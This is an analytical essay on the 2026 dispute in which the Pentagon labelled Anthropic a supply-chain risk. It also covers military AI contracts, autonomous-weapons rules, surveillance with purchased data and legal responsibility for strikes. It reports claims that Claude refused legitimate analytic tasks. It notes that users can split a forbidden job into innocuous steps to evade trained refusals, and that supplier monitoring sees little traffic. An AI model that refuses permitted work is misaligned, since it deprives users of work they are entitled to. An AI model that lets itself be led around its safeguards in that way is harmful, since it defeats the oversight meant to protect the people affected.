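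The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that its intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent.

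The rulings are compatible, but the judges read similar evidence differently. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The refusal appears to be one that Lin's order also covers, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon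 in AI Showdown With Anthropic Over Who Controls* (2026).

Both incidents are weak evidence that the military version would fail in combat. But according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Intelligence analysts handle such material every day, so the worry about refusals had some basis.

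On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had emerged by early December. Meanwhile, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though other agencies can still buy it.

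It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished removing Claude. US forces kept using it during the Iran campaign, and ETV Bharat described the removal as still under way in late September, after the 180 days had ended.

### What a supplier can enforce

A ban in a contract gives the supplier grounds to end the contract or sue, but only if it finds out about a breach. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. A monitoring tool in the military version scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. If an office used Claude to compile files on American protesters, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak or an official disclosure.

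Refusals trained into the model work even when nobody from the company is watching, but the model can judge a request only by the text it receives. A request to match two lists of phone numbers doesn't show whose numbers they are, and a user can split a forbidden job into steps that each look harmless. Refusals can also block legitimate work.

Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change those refusals, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and then installs when it chooses. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many other software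 suppliers could do the same.

OpenAI has kept more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an agreement under which the company runs its models in the cloud behind its own filters, which it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project. This arrangement could let OpenAI block requests as they arrive, but people can read only a small part of the traffic. If users sent a million requests a day and ten reviewers each read 500, the reviewers would see 0.5 per cent of the requests. Secrecy rules could also stop a reviewer who found an abuse from telling the public.

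OpenAI's filters give it the kind of power over a working system that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. The filters might also make OpenAI a supply-chain risk under Katsas's reading of "manipulate". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract, so the Pentagon has stronger grounds to object if a filter blocks a lawful task.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. A commander also needs to know in advance whether a tool will work.

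The best evidence for this argument is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. An officer facing a missile attack has no time to call a company for an exception. Anthropic says it has never believed it should take part in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policies. The company may have meant the offer to loosen its bans, but such a call would still have given it a say in an operation.

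Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly technical. Amodei supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He also says the Pentagon did not accept his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Independent trials could test his claim about reliability, and the results could change as models improve.

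A supplier that knows where its product fails should say so, especially when the Pentagon's testing office has fewer people to find faults. Punishing one company for such a warning gives others a reason to keep quiet. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about risks. The appeals court gave more weight to the war with Iran. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

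Surveillance is different because testing can't settle how much a government should know about its residents. Congress normally decides that, so the Pentagon's objection to a company's veto is stronger here. However, voters can't easily correct a programme they don't know about, and a company that declines to sell a service doesn't stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

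### Surveillance with data that anyone can buy

American law already forbids a good deal of domestic surveillance. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a special court's approval before agencies wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the armed forces' role in enforcing civilian law.

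These rules do not cover information that is for sale. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These records can reveal a lot when combined, even if each one reveals little.

Suppose a broker sells the locations of a million phones in a city, without names. A thousand are in one neighbourhood at night, and a thousand are in one office district during the working day. If people's homes and workplaces are unrelated, only about one phone will be in both groups (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1). Property records and a staff directory may then supply the owner's name. The phone's other locations could show visits to a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting, and its browsing records might show why the owner went.

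Ordinary software has long been able to join tables like these. Language models can also read posts, court filings and other untidy text, judge whether two similar names belong to the same person, and write up the result. If an analyst needed two hours for each profile, profiling a million people would take 1,000 analysts one year. If a model could produce each profile for ten cents, the total would be $100,000. The shortage of analysts once protected people whom nobody had a reason to investigate, and cheap software removes that protection.

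Mistakes would be hard to notice because most of the people affected would never see their profiles. If 1 per cent of the million profiles contained another person's records, 10,000 people could come under suspicion for places they had never visited. Accurate profiles can also do harm, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect officials to identify everyone there.

Lin's account contains no sign that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers such surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The danger is that a later government could interpret the law differently.

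### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its first published terms allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It was doubtful whether that limit covered commercially available data. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

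On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. The parties had not yet formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

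The addition addresses Amodei's example but has gaps. An agency that collected thousands of Americans' records while searching for foreign spies could say that it had not tracked those Americans deliberately. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The mention of purchased data is a good answer, since it would add almost nothing if the clause merely repeated existing law.

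OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. Its system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit does not apply where none of them does. OpenAI says the contract locks in the current versions of those laws and policies. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but the ban itself refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a court might apply whatever policy is in force at the time.

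OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which its cloud-only agreement excludes. That holds for a drone flying through jamming, but one with a working satellite link, such as Ukraine's Hornet, could in principle receive targets from a model in a data centre.

The terms of Google, xAI and the other suppliers are harder to compare. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and his January instruction covered every AI contract, so these companies have probably accepted some form of "any lawful use". That phrase doesn't show which refusals or filters each company has kept.

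Replacing Anthropic has made each company's limits easier to avoid, though it has not removed every limit. With eight cleared suppliers, an office may be able to try another model if one refuses a request. If each supplier independently had a 20 per cent chance of dropping a particular limit, the chance that at least one would drop it would be 83 per cent. A law requiring a warrant to buy Americans' location and browsing records would bind the agencies whichever model they used.

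## Rules on human judgment in the use of force

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons partly because American policy doesn't rule them out. The Pentagon's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

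The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise that judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where and why to release it and then letting it pick its own targets.

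Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew facing 30 incoming missiles can't approve each shot, while an officer choosing a house to bomb next week can study it for an hour. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. Testers can't check a weapon against a level nobody has set, and an official who sets a very low one hasn't clearly broken the rule.

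### What the directive requires

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that its pilot locks onto one truck fits that description, even if it loses its link on the way. The operator may also select a particular group, such as one column of tanks. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific group. If American forces flew Ukraine's Hornet, it could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the order its crew gave it.

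Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or prompt its operator for instructions. They also check the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the controls for switching the weapon off, the test results and the legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or setting requires new approval.

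Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. The largest exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects when attacks come too fast for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode works this way. The exemption is sensible, but the 2003 shootdowns show that a defensive weapon can also kill the wrong people. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

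Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. According to Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 revision.

The directive requires realistic operational testing whichever procurement route a programme takes, so programmes using middle-tier acquisition are not formally exempt. But the testing office has lost much of its staff, which makes compliance harder to check. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would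 monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The division that teaches these principles had also filled only three of its ten posts.

### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven recommends targets but does not fire on them, so it is largely exempt. If engineers build the same functions into a weapon, such as a launcher that shows its crew possible targets, the directive applies.

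The directive applies to hardware, but errors often occur in things it doesn't cover. In Minab, the mistake was in the target file, which no review under the directive would have examined.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software of the kill chain as a weapon system itself. That would bring testing closer to where mistakes arise. But if the definition were too broad, three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would have to review every map and database. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates, scores or ranks targets. To catch a case like Minab, testers would also have to examine the data the software uses.

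### The overdue update and the new targeting manual

NSPM-11, President Trump's June order on AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No new version was public by early December. An unpublished version may exist, but a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that moving too fast will remove people from decisions to kill, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-silhouette experiments with Kahn and worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should put the human role into law.

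The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April without announcing it. The manual describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", The Straits Times reports. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

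According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't conflict with the manual's chapter, which describes a possible future rather than present practice and authorises no particular weapon. But an official also told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 an operator has always been in the loop. That is wrong, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that need no further input from an operator.

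When a person monitors strikes instead of approving them, a slow response no longer holds up an attack. Suppose an officer is on the telephone for five minutes while the software proposes ten strikes. If the officer must approve each strike, none goes ahead during the call, but if strikes proceed unless the officer objects, all ten do. Letting the software proceed by default may save a base when it is launching interceptors at incoming missiles. When the targets are buildings, it allows strikes that no one has reviewed whenever the officer is distracted.

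### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far mainly required reports, which let lawmakers object to a weapon but don't prohibit any. The defense act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (in AGORA) requires the defense secretary to report any waiver under the directive within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

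Several bills would go further. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches and bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Its effect on drones would depend on what counts as authorisation. The bill would ban drones that find and attack targets on their own if an officer must approve each target, but it would change little if an order to search an area is enough.

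The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act has better prospects, because the committee's Republican majority accepted the language. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central register of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to use autonomy as fully as possible elsewhere.

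According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This clause would cover Maven, which the directive does not, but it repeats the directive's phrase without defining it. The record-keeping might matter more in practice, because investigators could see what the software showed an officer and compare rare errors across many units. The draft relies on the testing office to confirm that weapons work, but the Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut in that office's budget the same year.

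None of this was law by late November. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with a programme for reporting AI incidents, but a vote to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text on 28 November, Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

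### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires similar reviews. "Means or method" could plausibly include software that chooses what to attack, though states have not agreed that it does.

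A legal reviewer asks whether troops can use the weapon lawfully in the way the military intends. The answer rarely changes for a rifle, but for a program that recognises vehicles, it depends on how often and where the program mistakes a van for a troop carrier. Without test results, the reviewer has to guess, and a retrained model may need a new review.

Hegseth shortened legal reviews of counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. Lawyers should now finish them within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days seems fair for an interceptor, since its usual target has nobody on board. But anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and the memo treats delay as a risk in itself. If the Pentagon extended this approach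 to software that nominates buildings or people as targets, officials would find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to question it.

### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a final report on three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements for a possible agreement, but the group had not decided whether that agreement should be legally binding.

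The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Human rights groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that about 100 countries also wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Ukraine, which uses these weapons more than almost anyone, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026).

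The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and limits on the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control.

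The United States opposes new rules partly on humanitarian grounds. In another 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Weapons that do so would be worth having, but a treaty could allow them and still ban weapons that can't meet that standard. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it later described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that nobody can stop after launch and that kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such weapons, so banning them would constrain very little.

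The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block negotiations even when most are in favor. By August 2026, 66 of the 128 members were ready to negotiate on the draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one. A treaty could still make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

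Even a strong treaty from Geneva might not cover Maven and Lavender, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. Separate UN discussions in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly, but they were not treaty negotiations.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose software recommends striking a building, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a school. Several parties might be responsible, but the proof required differs for each. The standards below are simplified, and courts differ on the details.

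| Who | What a court would have to find | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its forces made the attack, and the attack broke the law of war | Few courts can hear the case unless the state agrees |
| Commander | Ordered the attack knowing that the target was civilian or the civilian harm clearly excessive; or failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | The commander may honestly have believed a bad file |
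| Operator | Carried out the attack with the same knowledge | The operator may have seen only a label and coordinates |
| Supplier | A defect caused the deaths, or the company knowingly helped to commit a crime | American law shields many military contractors |

In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because its soldiers' acts count as its own and nobody has to prove that a particular person was guilty. Getting compensation is much harder. American law generally bars claims against the government over combat in wartime or injuries in a foreign country, so the parents in Minab would be very unlikely to win in an American court.

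A war crimes conviction depends on what the accused knew and intended. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted commanders of attacks on civilians under a standard that included recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. The UN mission's finding of recklessness in Minab might therefore support a conviction under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

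Suppliers have a strong defence in the United States against claims over a product's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company had warned of dangers it knew about. The defence may apply less well to a ready-made language model, because the government did not specify its design. A victim would still have to show that the model caused the strike, and the evidence would probably be classified.

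A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town knowing that it can't tell civilians from fighters is responsible for an indiscriminate attack, even if software chose the target. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that they create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does what would be a crime for a person and nobody is guilty of it. Guilt is harder to establish when several people each make a modest mistake. For example, an analyst might leave an entry uncorrected, an engineer might omit a warning, and an officer might trust the screen. If a school is destroyed as a result, perhaps none of the three knew enough to be guilty of a war crime.

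That gap existed before AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for another building, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. AI can widen the gap by spreading a decision over more people and giving each of them less time. Governments could narrow it by using their own military law, which can punish negligence without proof of intent, though the military would then be judging its own mistakes.

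Test results also affect responsibility. A commander who has read that a tool mislabels one building in 20 can't later claim to have thought it reliable, but a commander whose army never tested the tool might. A duty to test would remove this advantage of not testing.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". This is mostly right as a statement of law. But it makes little sense to blame an operator who had no way of discovering a mistake, and blaming them would do little to prevent another.

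### What a reviewer would need

Campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control" in place of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some delegates in Geneva used a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a consultation that Reaching Critical Will covered, one delegation wanted to ban systems that allow neither context-appropriate judgement and control nor meaningful human control. Any of these phrases could be read loosely enough to permit almost anything, so the choice between them matters less than what an officer can do before a strike.

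The officer needs enough time to read the file and find a mistake. One of Lavender's users spent 20 seconds on each name, which was too little time to find one. The officer also needs information from outside the system under review. For a building, that means a recent image, the date and source of each claim, and some account of who uses it. The officer must also have the authority to refuse or postpone a strike without harm to their career. If superiors judge staff by how many targets they produce, as one Israeli source described, every refusal counts against the officer.

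The share of targets that an officer approves doesn't prove whether the officer is exercising control. A high approval rate may only mean that most of the targets are sound, and an officer can refuse targets without judging them. If 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong and an officer refuses 50 at random, the 5 per cent refusal rate looks careful, but on average the officer stops only two or three of the wrong ones.

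Armies could measure human control directly by planting mistakes in an exercise. They might mix 50 files with known errors into a long list, give some reviewers one minute for each file and others 15, and count the errors each group catches. If the first group finds 10 and the second finds 40, commanders would know that the faster reviewers missed 30 more errors. They could repeat the exercise with a senior officer pressing for results, to see whether reviewers who notice an error will still stop the strike.

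When an attack leaves only seconds to act, nobody can review each target, so people have to exercise control earlier by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act. Suppose a drone hunts military vehicles on a road for an hour, selects both that pass, and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If 60 civilian vehicles also pass, it will select 0.6 of them on average, so about 23 per cent of its targets will be civilian. If an officer instead sends the drone, with the same software, to a track near the front where two military vehicles and only one civilian vehicle pass in an hour, the share falls to about 0.5 per cent.
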